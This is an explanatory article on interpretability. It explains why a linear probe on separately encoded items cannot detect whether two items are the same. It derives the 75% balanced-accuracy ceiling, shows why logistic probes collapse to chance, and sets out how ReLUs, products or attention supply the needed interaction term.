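# Why a linear probe cannot read equality from separate encodings of two items

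## Linear probes and the same-different task

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the internal activity of a neural network to find out what information that activity carries. It multiplies each of the network's internal numbers by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. Researchers have used linear probes to look inside language models for the grammatical category of a word, the sentiment of a film review and the latitude of a city. They have also looked for relations, the most basic of which is whether two items, such as two shapes in a picture or two words in a sentence, are the same or different.

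A linear probe computes a weighted sum, which can detect redness from a good description of an object but cannot determine whether two objects match from separate descriptions of them. If a linear probe distinguishes "same" from "different", this suggests that the network itself compared the two items.

### Activations, encodings and probes

A neural network turns its input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, usually applies a nonlinear function, and produces a new list. The numbers a layer produces for a particular input are its activations. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) treats them as a vector, a point in a space with as many dimensions as there are numbers in the list. Here, an item is one of the two things being compared, and its encoding is the vector of activations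 that represents it in the network.

Encodings in real networks have hundreds or thousands of entries, and often no single entry stands for a recognisable property, so a toy encoding is easier to follow. Suppose a network represents each coloured shape by two numbers. The first is 0 for red and 1 for blue, and the second is 0 for a circle and 1 for a square. A blue circle then has the encoding (1, 0).

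For activations h₁, h₂, …, hₙ, a linear probe has one weight per activation and a threshold t, and it answers "yes" when

w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ > t.

In the toy network, the weights 1 and 0 with a threshold of ½ give a perfect probe for "blue". Alain and Bengio (2016), who named these classifiers "probes" in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, use a slightly more general formula. They compute a weighted sum plus a constant for each class and pick the class with the largest total. With only two classes the formulas agree, because one total is larger than the other when their difference exceeds zero, and that difference is also a weighted sum plus a constant.

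To train a probe, a researcher runs the network on many inputs with known labels, records the activations at some layer, and searches for the probe weights that best predict the labels. This search is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck at a local optimum that is worse than the best solution overall. The network itself does not change. Alain and Bengio compare their probes to thermometers, which measure the temperature at many places without altering it. The researcher then tests the probe on inputs not used in training.

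A linear probe measures the form of information more than its presence. Alain and Bengio put probes at successive depths of ResNet-50, an image classifier, and had each predict the category of the picture. The error fell from 99% on the raw image to 31% at the deepest layer they list. No layer can hold more information about the image than the layer before it, because that layer's output is its only input. They compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the file's raw bytes. The printout holds at least as much information, but a person could quickly recognize the lion only from the photograph. Similarly, successive layers of ResNet-50 rearrange the information in the pixels until a weighted sum can extract it.

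Researchers sometimes use more powerful classifiers, but there are two reasons to use linear ones. The first comes from neuroscience. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) reports that many neuroscientists regard a linear readout as the most faithful imitation of what a downstream brain region or layer could extract, although it adds that most layer-to-layer transformations in language networks are nonlinear. The second reason, which matters more for sameness, is that a linear probe can compute less, so less of its success can come from the probe's own computation.

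### Same or different

In the same-different task, a subject receives two items and has to say whether they are the same. Honeybees and ducklings can do it. Neural networks are usually given a visual version. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, use the standard setup, in which each image contains two objects on a white background and the network classifies the image as "same" or "different". The task needs a definition of "same", since two photographs of one species of parrot show the same species but differ in their pixels. Tartaglini and colleagues count two objects as the same only if they agree pixel for pixel. Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, build objects from sixteen shapes and sixteen colours and require both shape and colour to match.

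Unlike ordinary image recognition, the same-different task cannot be solved from the features of either object alone. A pair of blue triangles is "same", and so is a pair of red circles. Matthew Ricci, a machine-learning researcher, made this point in Quanta Magazine's *Same or Different?*, an article about the trouble networks then had with the task. *Not-So-CLEVR* (Kim, Ricci and Serre, 2018) tested convolutional networks, then the dominant kind for images, on 23 visual puzzles. They did uniformly worse on puzzles about sameness than on puzzles about spatial arrangement, such as whether one shape lies inside another. Networks have since overcome this difficulty. Five years later, Tartaglini and colleagues reported close to 100% accuracy on unfamiliar objects, using networks that already had extensive training on other images.

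A small case will do for most of the argument. Let the items be either red or blue and either a circle or a square, and let "same" mean that both colour and shape match. There are four items, and so sixteen ordered pairs:

| First item ↓ / second item → | Red circle | Red square | Blue circle | Blue square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | same | different | different | different |
| Red square | different | same | different | different |
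| Blue circle | different | different | same | different |
| Blue square | different | different | different | same |

Four pairs are "same" and twelve are "different", so a classifier that always answers "different" is right on 75% of the pairs. This is one reason experimenters often balance the classes. Tartaglini and colleagues, for example, use 3,200 images of each kind in each test set. The table also illustrates Ricci's point numerically. Knowing that the first item is a red circle does not help predict the answer, because one of its four possible partners makes the pair "same" and three make it "different", and the same holds for the other three items.

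### Four points that no line divides

Colour alone is enough to show the difficulty for a weighted sum. If red is 0 and blue is 1, a pair of items becomes a pair of bits. "Different colour" is then the logical function XOR (exclusive or), which is true when exactly one of the two bits is 1. "Same colour" is its negation, XNOR.

| Colours | First bit | Second bit | XOR ("different") | XNOR ("same") |
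|---|---|---|---|---|
| red, red | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| red, blue | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| blue, red | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| blue, blue | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Taking the two bits as coordinates puts the four cases at the corners of a square, with S for "same" and D for "different":

```
second bit

   1  |   D           S
      |
      |
   0  |   S           D
      +-------------------
          0           1     first bit
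```

A linear probe on two numbers draws a straight line across this picture and classifies the points on one side as "same". No line has both S corners on one side and both D corners on the other. The S corners lie at the ends of one diagonal and the D corners at the ends of the other, and the diagonals cross in the middle of the square, so the midpoint would have to be on both sides. A line can get at most three of the four cases right, by cutting off a single corner. XOR and XNOR are the only two of the sixteen possible functions of two bits that a straight line cannot separate.

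Questions of this type are older than modern neural networks. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied which functions particular architectures could and could not represent. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) cite this work in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks.

When items have two features, a pair is "same" only if the XNOR for each feature is true. A red circle and a red square match in colour but not in shape, so they count as different.

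The board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs, provides a real example of the one-feature case. Whether a disc belongs to the player about to move is the XNOR of two bits, whether the disc is black and whether it is black's turn. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes on a network that had learned to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. One set of probes classified each square as "black", "white" or "empty", and its accuracy never exceeded 75%. Another set classified each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", and reached 99% by layer 4. The low accuracy for black and white fits the same explanation, since recovering a disc's colour from only whether it is "mine" and whose turn it is requires another XNOR. A nonlinear probe, which can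 compute an XNOR, recovered black and white with up to 98.7% accuracy.

### Where the pairs come from

To train a probe on sameness, a researcher needs activations for pairs of items, and there are two quite different ways to get them.

One way around this limit is to put both items into a single input. The Othello network receives the whole game so far, and the networks of Lepori and colleagues receive an image with two objects. Those networks are vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches, keep a vector of activations for each patch, and let the vectors exchange information through attention. After a few layers, the vector at the position of one object may, but need not, depend on what the other object is. In a language model that works from left to right, the activations at the first of two words cannot depend on the second word, but those at the second can depend on both.

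The other way is to run the network on each item alone and then join the two vectors, usually end to end. In the toy network, a red square (0, 1) and a blue circle (1, 0) would give the joined vector (0, 1, 1, 0), and the probe would have four weights. The network never processes the two items together, so it cannot compare them. The encodings are separate because each item's vector does not depend on the other item.

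A single study can probe both separate and joint encodings of two items. *SpatialProbe* (2026) tests how vision-language models, which take both images and text, represent three-dimensional objects, and some of its questions involve two observations. The models' image encoder processes each observation separately, so *SpatialProbe* concatenates the two embeddings. It also uses activations from image tokens that attend to the other observation, and a single averaged vector from these tokens can carry information about both. A probe's accuracy would not show which kind of vector it was given, but only the second kind could hold the result of a comparison by the model.

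### From a successful probe to a comparison

A linear probe cannot compare two items itself, so if it can tell "same" from "different", the network must have already compared them.

If this argument is sound, sameness is a better target for a probe than most properties. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) criticises the usual practice of training a linear probe and declaring a factor represented if accuracy is high. For a property like colour, high accuracy doesn't show whether the network did anything, because the colour was already in the input. *When Does Synthetic Relational Data Teach Models to Use Relations?* (2026) contains a clear case of this problem.

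That paper probed a network for tables of linked data for properties such as which table a cell came from. The probes scored at or near the maximum even when the network's weights were random, and training raised the scores by less than 1.4 percentage points. The paper argues that a more informative target would depend on information missing from the cell's own input, so that the network would have to compute across tables. Sameness is such a target, since neither item alone contains the answer.

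A linear probe is practical because it needs only recorded activations, labels and a few minutes of fitting. Tracing how a network carries out a comparison means working through its attention operations and intervening on its activations one component at a time. A researcher can also fit a probe at every layer. *Investigating Relational Reasoning in VLMs* (2026) does this with a vision-language model to see which patterns appear early, which need deeper computation and which never emerge. With a probe for sameness, the layer at which accuracy first rises would mark where the network compares the two items.

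The inference also applies to networks that nobody trained to compare anything. Tartaglini and colleagues fitted linear probes to the image embeddings of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. Without further training of CLIP, the probes separated "same" from "different" images with a median accuracy between 80% and 100%, depending on the type of object. By the reasoning above, CLIP must already have been comparing the objects in its pictures.

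## Why a weighted sum of separate encodings cannot detect equality

When a linear probe detects equality, we can infer that the network compared the two items only if the probe cannot compare them by itself. The square with its four corners showed that it cannot for single-bit items. Real encodings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but the extra weights this gives the probe do not help if the two items are encoded separately, and the proof takes only a few lines.

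### A score with two parts

A network represents item x in the first position as a vector f(x), and item y in the second position as a vector g(y). The functions f and g may differ and may be arbitrarily complicated. Because the encodings are separate, f(x) does not depend on y, and g(y) does not depend on x.

A linear probe on the joined vector has one set of weights, w, for the first half and another, v, for the second. It computes

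score(x, y) = w·f(x) + v·g(y),

where the dot means "multiply each activation by its weight and add up the products". The first term is a single number that depends only on x, and the second is a single number that depends only on y. Calling them a(x) and c(y) gives

score(x, y) = a(x) + c(y).

A score of this form is called an additive score. Adding the two vectors instead of joining them also gives an additive score, because w·(f(x) + g(y)) = w·f(x) + w·g(y), except that both items now get the same weights.

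Hessel and Lee (2020) observe in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?* that a linear model on joined image and text features is the sum of an image classifier and a text classifier, so an image contributes a fixed amount to the score whatever text comes with it. Likewise, a red circle in the first position moves the score by the same amount whether the second item is another red circle or a blue square. A weighted sum therefore cannot detect sameness, because the first red circle should count toward "same" when the second item is a red circle and toward "different" when it is a blue square.

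### Four pairs that no additive score can sort

Take any two different items x and y. They form four ordered pairs, with these scores:

| Pair | Correct answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (x, x) | same | a(x) + c(x) |
| (y, y) | same | a(y) + c(y) |
| (x, y) | different | a(x) + c(y) |
| (y, x) | different | a(y) + c(x) |

The two "same" scores add up to a(x) + c(x) + a(y) + c(y), and so do the two "different" scores.

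Suppose a probe with threshold t classified all four pairs correctly. Both "same" scores would exceed t, so their total would exceed 2t. Neither "different" score would exceed t, so their total would be at most 2t. The totals are equal, so this is impossible. If the probe instead answers "same" below the threshold, the inequalities reverse and the same contradiction follows.

This is a standard argument in the theory of Boolean functions, which map strings of bits to a single bit. *Linear read-once and related Boolean functions* (2018) calls a function k-summable if, for some number m from two to k, m "true" inputs have the same coordinate-by-coordinate sum as m "false" inputs. It cites a theorem that a weighted sum and a threshold can compute a function exactly when the function is not k-summable for any k. Equality is 2-summable, the smallest possible case, because two true inputs have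 the same sum as two false ones. Four such inputs are enough to rule out a weighted sum and threshold however many variables the function has, and *Chamber geometry and specification numbers of Boolean threshold functions* (2026) uses four to refute a conjecture about a family of functions with arbitrarily many variables.

In *Comparing Classical and Quantum Variational Classifiers on the XOR Problem*, Seilkhan and Taizhanov (2026) prove the two-bit case algebraically by showing that four inequalities cannot all hold.

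The proof applies not only to identity but to any relation that holds for (x, x) and (y, y) but fails for (x, y) and (y, x), such as "belongs to the same species" when x and y are of different species. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) state the result in this general form in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* If each component of an input has its own block of entries, a linear readout adds up one value per component, so it cannot learn an equivalence relation even on its training pairs.

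### More dimensions, deeper encoders, mixing and noise

Longer encodings do not help. A probe with ten thousand weights per item still reduces each item to one number, and the proof uses only those two numbers.

Hessel and Lee demonstrated this with pairs of random vectors in 100 dimensions. They labelled each pair by whether the two vectors pointed in broadly similar directions, which is a graded version of equality. They then used random linear maps to expand one vector to 2,000 entries and the other to 1,000. A linear model given all 3,000 numbers reached 52.8% accuracy on the test pairs, where guessing gives 50%. With about 500 test pairs, chance alone could easily produce that difference. A classifier that could multiply entries of one vector by entries of the other reached 99.6%, and a neural network reached 99.0%. When Hessel and Lee replaced these two models' predictions with their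 closest additive approximations, accuracy fell to 49.4% and 53.8%, respectively.

Deeper processing of each item alone does not help either. Even if f had a hundred layers and were trained together with the probe to detect sameness, its output would still affect the score only through a(x), which takes one value for each x. Nonlinear processing helps only when it acts on both items together.

The probe's score is still additive if the two encodings are linearly mixed before the probe reads them. Suppose that every activation the probe receives is a weighted sum of entries from both encodings. The probe then takes a weighted sum of these sums, which separates into a part that depends only on x and a part that depends only on y.

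The same limit applies when neuroscientists ask what one brain area could read from another. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* analyses a navigation task in which the rewarded direction is the XOR of a sample cue and a test cue. A linear decoder cannot recover that direction if some cells carry only the sample cue and the rest only the test cue, but it can if cells respond to nonlinear combinations of the two. *Neural population coding*, a review, notes that linear combinations are not enough. In its example, two neurons mix their inputs linearly, the responses to a set of stimuli all fall on a line, and reading out the information requires a complex nonlinear operation.

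The proof extends to noisy encodings, where a network encodes the same item differently on different occasions, for example because the photographs differ, provided that the noise in one item's encoding is independent of the other item and of that item's noise. Imagine drawing one noisy encoding of x and one of y for each position. These four fixed vectors combine to give all four pairs, so by the proof the probe gets at least one pair wrong. This is true of every draw, so the probe's average accuracies on the four pairs add up to at most 3 out of 4. The imagined draws give the right averages because the accuracy on each pair depends only on the noise in its two encodings, which is independent in the real experiment too.

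Seilkhan and Taizhanov placed a cloud of noisy points around each corner of the XOR square and trained several classifiers on them. Logistic regression, the usual method for fitting a linear probe, failed to represent XOR reliably, but a network with one hidden layer classified every test point correctly at moderate noise.

A linear probe could detect equality if it were given products of an activation from one item and an activation from the other. Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, construct a network with only four hidden units that distinguishes pairs of identical random vectors from pairs of different ones almost perfectly.

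### The 75% ceiling

An additive score can correctly classify three of the four ordered pairs that two items form, but never all four. This extends to any number of items if the test set is a complete design, which pairs every item with every item, including itself, in both orders.

With n items, a complete design has n "same" pairs and n(n − 1) "different" pairs. Let S be the number of "same" pairs that the probe gets right and D the number of "different" pairs. There are n(n − 1)/2 ways to choose two items, and for each choice the probe gets at most three of the four pairs right. Adding up over all choices counts every "different" pair once, but it counts the pair (x, x) n − 1 times, once for each possible partner of x. So

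(n − 1)S + D ≤ 3 × n(n − 1)/2,

and dividing by n(n − 1) gives

S/n + D/(n(n − 1)) ≤ 3/2.

The two terms on the left are the accuracy on "same" pairs and the accuracy on "different" pairs. Their average, the balanced accuracy, therefore cannot exceed 75%.

One simple rule that reaches the ceiling gives each item x a rank r(x), with no ties, and answers "same" whenever r(x) ≥ r(y). Its score, r(x) − r(y), is additive, with a(x) = r(x) and c(y) = −r(y), and its threshold is just below zero. Every "same" pair scores zero, so the rule gets all of them right. It gets a "different" pair wrong only when the higher-ranked item comes first, which is true of exactly one of (x, y) and (y, x), so it scores 50% on "different" pairs.

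If the network encodes an item the same way in both positions, a linear probe can implement this rule with almost any weights. The probe applies the weights to the first item's encoding and their negatives to the second's. The weights only need to assign different numbers to different items, which randomly chosen weights nearly always do as long as the encodings differ.

Additive scores work well for ranking. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025) describes how linear regression gives each item a scalar rank, so that a model can judge whether A comes above B by comparing two numbers. Lippl and Stachenfeld remark that the ordering and equivalence tasks look superficially similar, although models restricted to additive scores on new pairs can solve only the ordering task. In an ordering, (x, y) and (y, x) have opposite answers, so the matching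 totals cause no conflict.

The coloured shapes make this concrete. In the toy encoding from before, weights of 2 for colour and 1 for shape rank the red circle at 0, the red square at 1, the blue circle at 2 and the blue square at 3. On the joined vector the probe's weights are (2, 1, −2, −1), and the sixteen scores are:

| First item ↓ / second item → | Red circle | Red square | Blue circle | Blue square |
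|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Red square | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Blue circle | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Blue square | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

With a threshold of −½, the probe labels every pair on or below the diagonal "same". It classifies all four "same" pairs correctly and six of the twelve "different" pairs, for a balanced accuracy of 75%. In any two rows and the corresponding columns, the two diagonal scores have the same total as the two off-diagonal scores. For the red square and the blue circle, the diagonal scores are 0 and 0 and the off-diagonal scores are −1 and 1, so both totals are 0.

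Ordinary accuracy would give a misleading picture here, because "different" pairs outnumber "same" pairs three to one. Four linear rules for the same sixteen pairs show how far the two measures can diverge:

| Rule for answering "same" | Weights | Threshold | "Same" pairs right | "Different" pairs right | Ordinary accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | (0, 0, 0, 0) | ½ | 0 of 4 | 12 of 12 | 75% | 50% |
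| Both items are red circles | (−1, −1, −1, −1) | −½ | 1 of 4 | 12 of 12 | 81.25% | 62.5% |
| Both items are blue | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 1½ | 2 of 4 | 10 of 12 | 75% | 66.7% |
| First item ranks at or above second | (2, 1, −2, −1) | −½ | 4 of 4 | 6 of 12 | 62.5% | 75% |

The rule that recognises only a pair of red circles has the highest ordinary accuracy, and the ranking rule has the lowest. The 75% accuracy from never answering "same" is also unrelated to the ceiling. It depends on the number of items, and would be 90% with ten items instead of four.

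### A lower ceiling when both items get the same weights

The ranking rule needs opposite weights for the two items. If the network uses one encoder for both items, a probe on the sum or average of their encodings cannot weight them oppositely. Its score is a(x) + a(y), so it gives (x, y) and (y, x) the same answer.

To find the ceiling in this case, call an item "high" if its own "same" pair comes out right, that is, if 2a(x) > t. Let k of the n items be high. For each high item a(x) exceeds t/2, so two different high items together exceed t, and the probe wrongly calls them "same". There are k(k − 1) such ordered pairs. At best, the probe gets all other "different" pairs right. The balanced accuracy is then at most

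½ × [k/n + 1 − k(k − 1)/(n(n − 1))] = ½ + k(n − k)/(2n(n − 1)).

The product k(n − k) is largest when half of the items are high. For an even number of items, the ceiling is then ½ + n/(8(n − 1)). This is 75% for two items, 66.7% for four and 64.3% for eight, and it approaches 62.5% as the number of items grows. In the table above, "both items are blue" reaches the ceiling for four items. The blue shapes are the high items, and the probe is wrong on the two red "same" pairs and the two pairs that combine a blue circle with a blue square.

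*Diffeomorphic Learning* (2018) includes a task of this kind. Each input has 50 coordinates. Two of them, in random positions, are each 1 or −1, and the rest are zero. The class depends on whether the two nonzero values are equal. Each input is thus the sum of two vectors with one nonzero entry each. With 100 training examples per class, logistic regression had an error rate of 50.5%, and a linear support vector machine, which also fits a weighted sum, had an error rate of 51.1%. Both performed at chance, far below even the lower ceiling.

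### What a trained probe learns

These error rates result from how probes are usually trained. A linear rule with a balanced accuracy of 75% may exist, but the usual training methods minimise a loss, a smoother measure of error, instead of maximising accuracy. For sameness, a probe that gives the same output for every input generally has the lowest loss.

A weighted sum cannot detect equality because the average activations of the two classes depend only on how often each item appears in each position within each class, not on which items are paired together. The average of the first half of the joined vector over the "same" pairs is the average of f(x), weighted by how often each item comes first in those pairs. The average over the "different" pairs is calculated the same way, using how often each item comes first in those pairs. The same holds for the second half of the vector and the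 items that come second.

In a complete design, each item comes first in one of the n "same" pairs and in n − 1 of the n(n − 1) "different" pairs, a share of 1/n in both classes. The same holds for the second position, so the two class means are equal, however rich the encodings are. For the coloured shapes, the joined vectors of the four "same" pairs are (0, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 1), (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1), with mean (½, ½, ½, ½). Among the twelve "different" pairs, every shape appears three times in each position, so the mean is also (½, ½, ½, ½).

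Logistic regression turns a score s into a probability of "same", σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and its loss is the average of −log of the probability assigned to the correct answer. Let z be 1 for a "same" pair and 0 for a "different" pair, and let h be the joined vector. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is the average of

(σ(s) − z) × h.

Suppose that the classes carry equal total weight in training, and set all the weights and the constant to zero. Every score is then 0 and every probability is ½, so each "same" pair contributes −½h and each "different" pair contributes ½h. The average is

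¼ × (mean of "different" − mean of "same") = 0.

The gradient for the constant is also zero, because the classes balance. The logistic loss is convex, so any point where the gradient is zero is a global minimum. Training therefore cannot achieve a lower loss than the probe with zero weights, which gives every pair the same score. This probe classifies all of one class correctly and none of the other, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. If one class is larger, the best constant shifts to match the class sizes, but the best weights are still zero. Penalising large weights does not change this, since zero weights incur no penalty.

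*LEACE* (2023) proves a more general theorem. If the class means are equal, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor, for any convex loss. The proof uses Jensen's inequality, by which the average loss over a class is at least the loss at the class's average score. Equal class means give both classes the same average score, so always predicting that score does at least as well. Conversely, if no linear predictor improves on the best constant under any convex loss, the class means must be equal.

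That work is meant to delete a concept, such as gender, from a model's activations by editing them until the class means match. When all items are equally frequent, the means for "same" and "different" already match.

A squared-error calculation leads to the same conclusion. Hessel and Lee show how to find the additive function closest to any table of values. Its value in each cell is the row average plus the column average, minus the average of the whole table. If the sixteen-pair table has 1 for "same" and 0 for "different", every row and every column contains a single 1, so the row, column and whole-table averages are all ¼. The closest additive function is therefore ¼ + ¼ − ¼ = ¼ in every cell. Everything that distinguishes "same" from "different" is in the interaction term, the part that is not a sum of a contribution from each item.

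### Why training misses the ranking rule

Training leads to a constant probability rather than the ranking rule, even though the rule has a balanced accuracy of 75%, because the constant has a lower loss. With the weights (2, 1, −2, −1) and a threshold of −½, the rule gets every "same" pair right by a margin of only ½, which gives a loss of 0.47. It gets the "different" pairs below the diagonal wrong by margins of up to 3½, and the worst of them has a loss of 3.53. The average loss over all "different" pairs is 1.31, so weighting the two classes equally gives an average of 0.89. A constant probability of ½ has a loss of 0.69. Making all the rule's weights smaller reduces its loss, but the loss stays above 0.69 until the weights reach zero.

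*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws a related distinction between trained probes and linear scores in general. It measures probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. When the two classes have equal means, a linear score can still have an AUROC other than 0.5. But a probe that fully minimises a strictly convex loss, such as the logistic loss, outputs a constant on its training data, so its AUROC there is exactly 0.5. A trained probe can therefore be uninformative even when an informative linear score exists.

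They also find that information can survive inside subgroups. After an edit that equalised the overall class means in embeddings of chest X-rays, the presence of a chest tube remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. Sameness is similarly detectable when the first item is fixed. If the first item is always a red circle, "same" means that the second item is a red circle, and weights of −1 on its colour and −1 on its shape, with a threshold of −½, identify it perfectly. Each of the other three possible first items also has its own perfect linear probe. No single linear probe can combine the four, because the weights on the second item would have to depend on the first item, which can only add a constant to the score.

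### Two reference points

Both 50% and 75% matter for interpreting a probe's balanced accuracy, but they mean different things. 50% is the accuracy that logistic regression should reach when trained on separate encodings with equal item frequencies. In a real sample of pairs, the frequencies are only approximately equal, so the class means differ slightly, the fitted weights are small but not zero, and accuracy on new pairs is near 50% rather than exactly 50%.

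The 75% limit applies to every linear probe, regardless of how its weights were found. If a probe exceeds this limit on a complete design by more than sampling error, its score is not additive, so the activations must contain an interaction term. For a probe on summed or averaged encodings from a single encoder, the limit is lower, between 62.5% and 75% depending on the number of items.

A balanced accuracy of 70% is too high for a logistic probe trained on separate encodings with equal item frequencies, unless the sample is small. But it doesn't prove that the activations contain an interaction term, since an additive score can also reach 70%. Unequal item frequencies, or a training method that maximises accuracy directly, could have led the probe to learn such a score. Comparing item frequencies between the classes, or refitting the probe after equalising them, would help distinguish these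 explanations.

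## How equality resembles XOR, and what it takes to compute it

The network has to add an interaction term to the activations before a linear probe can detect equality reliably. This takes very little computation, although the comparison with XOR can suggest otherwise, because XOR is also the smallest case of parity, one of the hardest functions to compute with a weighted sum and a threshold. "Different" and parity are the same function only when each item has a single binary feature. With more features, equality is much easier to compute than parity.

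### An AND of XNORs

Let each item have d binary features, coded as 1 or −1. If xᵢ and yᵢ are the values of feature i for the two items, the product xᵢyᵢ is 1 when they match and −1 when they differ, which is their XNOR. Equality is the AND of all d XNORs.

A sum and a threshold are enough to compute this AND. The sum

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + x_d y_d

equals d when the items are the same, and each mismatch lowers it by 2. It is at most d − 2 for different items, so a threshold of d − 1 separates the two classes.

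The coloured shapes have d = 2. Let red and circle be −1, and blue and square be 1. With a red circle, (−1, −1), as the first item, the four possible second items give these values:

| Second item | Encoding | Colour product | Shape product | Sum | Product of all four inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | (−1, −1) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Red square | (−1, 1) | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Blue circle | (1, −1) | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
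| Blue square | (1, 1) | −1 | −1 | −2 | 1 |

The sum is 2 when the two items are the same and 0 or −2 when they are different. This also holds for the other three choices of first item, so a threshold of 1 classifies all sixteen pairs correctly.

Minsky and Papert (1967), in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, introduced the order of a function, which measures how far the function is from a simple weighted sum. The order is the smallest k for which the function can be computed by comparing a weighted sum with a threshold, where each term in the sum depends on at most k inputs. Functions of order 1 are those a linear probe can compute from the raw bits. XOR and XNOR have order 2. Equality also has order 2, however many features the items have, as the sum above shows.

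Minsky and Papert showed that, in general, an AND of two functions of order 1 can have any order. In their example, A, B and C are large separate regions of a picture. "More points in A than in C" has order 1, and so does "more points in B than in C", but their AND has a high order. Adding the two differences does not work, because a large surplus in A can offset a shortfall in B. Equality avoids this problem because each XNOR contributes exactly 1 or −1. The sum reaches its maximum only if every feature matches, so matches on other features cannot make up for a mismatch.

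### Why parity is harder

The parity of a string of bits is whether the number of 1s is odd. With the bits coded as 1 and −1, the parity of a pair of items is the product of all 2d inputs, as in the last column of the table. It depends only on whether the number of mismatches is odd or even, so it is 1 for two red circles but also for a red circle and a blue square, which have two mismatches. Equality combines the d XNORs with an AND, so it requires every bit to match.

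In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert proved that the parity of n bits has order n, so at least one term must depend on every input. They suppose that terms that each depend on at most k inputs suffice. Reordering the bits does not change their parity, so averaging the weighted sum over all orderings gives another sum that computes parity. The averaged sum depends only on how many bits are 1, and it is a polynomial of degree at most k in that number. As the number of 1s rises from 0 to n, the parity changes at every step, so the polynomial must cross the threshold n times. A polynomial of degree k can cross it at most k times, so k must be at least n.

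*Almost every Boolean function has central threshold degree* (Anthony, 2026) proves a 1991 conjecture that almost every Boolean function of an even number n of bits has order (which the paper calls threshold degree) exactly n/2. Two items with ten features each give n = 20, so a typical function has order 10, while equality has order 2 and parity has order 20.

The number of terms differs even more. *Polynomials that Sign Represent Parity and Descartes' Rule of Signs* gives another proof that a polynomial for the parity of n bits, coded as 0 and 1, needs all 2ⁿ possible terms, which is 1,048,576 for twenty bits. In the same coding, the XNOR of two bits is 1 − xᵢ − yᵢ + 2xᵢyᵢ, so equality needs only 31 terms: a constant, the twenty bits and ten products.

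### Rectified units

The simplest way to compare two numbers in a neural network uses rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. Two of them give the absolute difference:

ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x) = |x − y|.

A network can compare two items with d features by using two units per feature. Each pair of units has outputs that add up to 0 if the items have the same value for that feature, and to a positive number if they differ. The total over all features is 0 only if the items are equal, so a linear probe on these 2d units can detect equality by giving each one a weight of −1.

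Two units are enough for any finite number of items if the network first reduces each item to a single number. The ranking rule for the coloured shapes does this. Its score, r(x) − r(y), is 0 for every "same" pair and has an absolute value of at least 1 for every "different" pair, so a threshold of ½ on the absolute value separates all sixteen pairs.

A probe that reads only one ReLU unit cannot compute equality. The unit's output never falls as its weighted sum rises, so a threshold on the output either gives the same answer for every pair or is equivalent to a threshold on an additive score. But transformer layers add their output to their input, which can let a probe read both the original score u and ReLU(u). One unit is then enough, because |u| = 2ReLU(u) − u.

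Reducing each item to one number is sensitive to noise when there are many items. Ten binary features give 1,024 items, whose ranks run from 0 to 1,023, and neighbouring ranks differ by only 1. A little noise would make neighbouring items indistinguishable. Comparing feature by feature is more robust, since the sum of the ten absolute differences runs only from 0 to 10.

If the items can be any vectors of real numbers, no continuous network that answers "same" when one output exceeds another can detect equality perfectly. If such a network gives the right answer for (x, x), a sufficiently small change to the second vector leaves the answer unchanged. Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*. They also constructed a network that adds up the absolute differences and answers "same" if the total is below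 a tolerance. For any finite set of pairs, some tolerance classifies all of them correctly, but for any tolerance, there are two different vectors close enough together that the network answers "same". This limit matters little for items such as words or coloured shapes, which are a fixed distance apart.

### Products and squared distances

A network that can multiply needs only one step to compute equality. If all encodings have the same length, each item's encoding has a larger dot product with itself than with any other item's encoding. The ±1 coding meets this condition because every encoding has squared length d.

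The dot product can fail if the lengths differ. In the 0 and 1 coding, a red circle is (0, 0), and its dot product with every item is 0. A blue circle is (1, 0), and its dot product is 1 both with itself and with a blue square, (1, 1). The squared distance,

‖x − y‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2x·y,

works for any lengths, because it is zero only when the encodings are identical. The first two terms are additive, so the dot product supplies the whole interaction term.

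The number of products a network needs depends on what the encodings already contain. If each encoding includes the item's rank and its square, one product across the items is enough for equality, since (r(x) − r(y))² = r(x)² + r(y)² − 2r(x)r(y). Parity also needs only one product across the items if each encoding includes the parity of its own item. The large gap in order between equality and parity therefore applies to raw bits, and good encodings can remove it.

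### Attention

Attention has such a product built in. An attention head moves information to one position in the input from other positions. It computes a vector called a query at the receiving position and one called a key at each source, and scores each source by the dot product of its key with the query. The head converts these scores into attention weights, which are proportional to e raised to the score and add up to 1. Its output is the weighted average of a third vector from each source, called its value.

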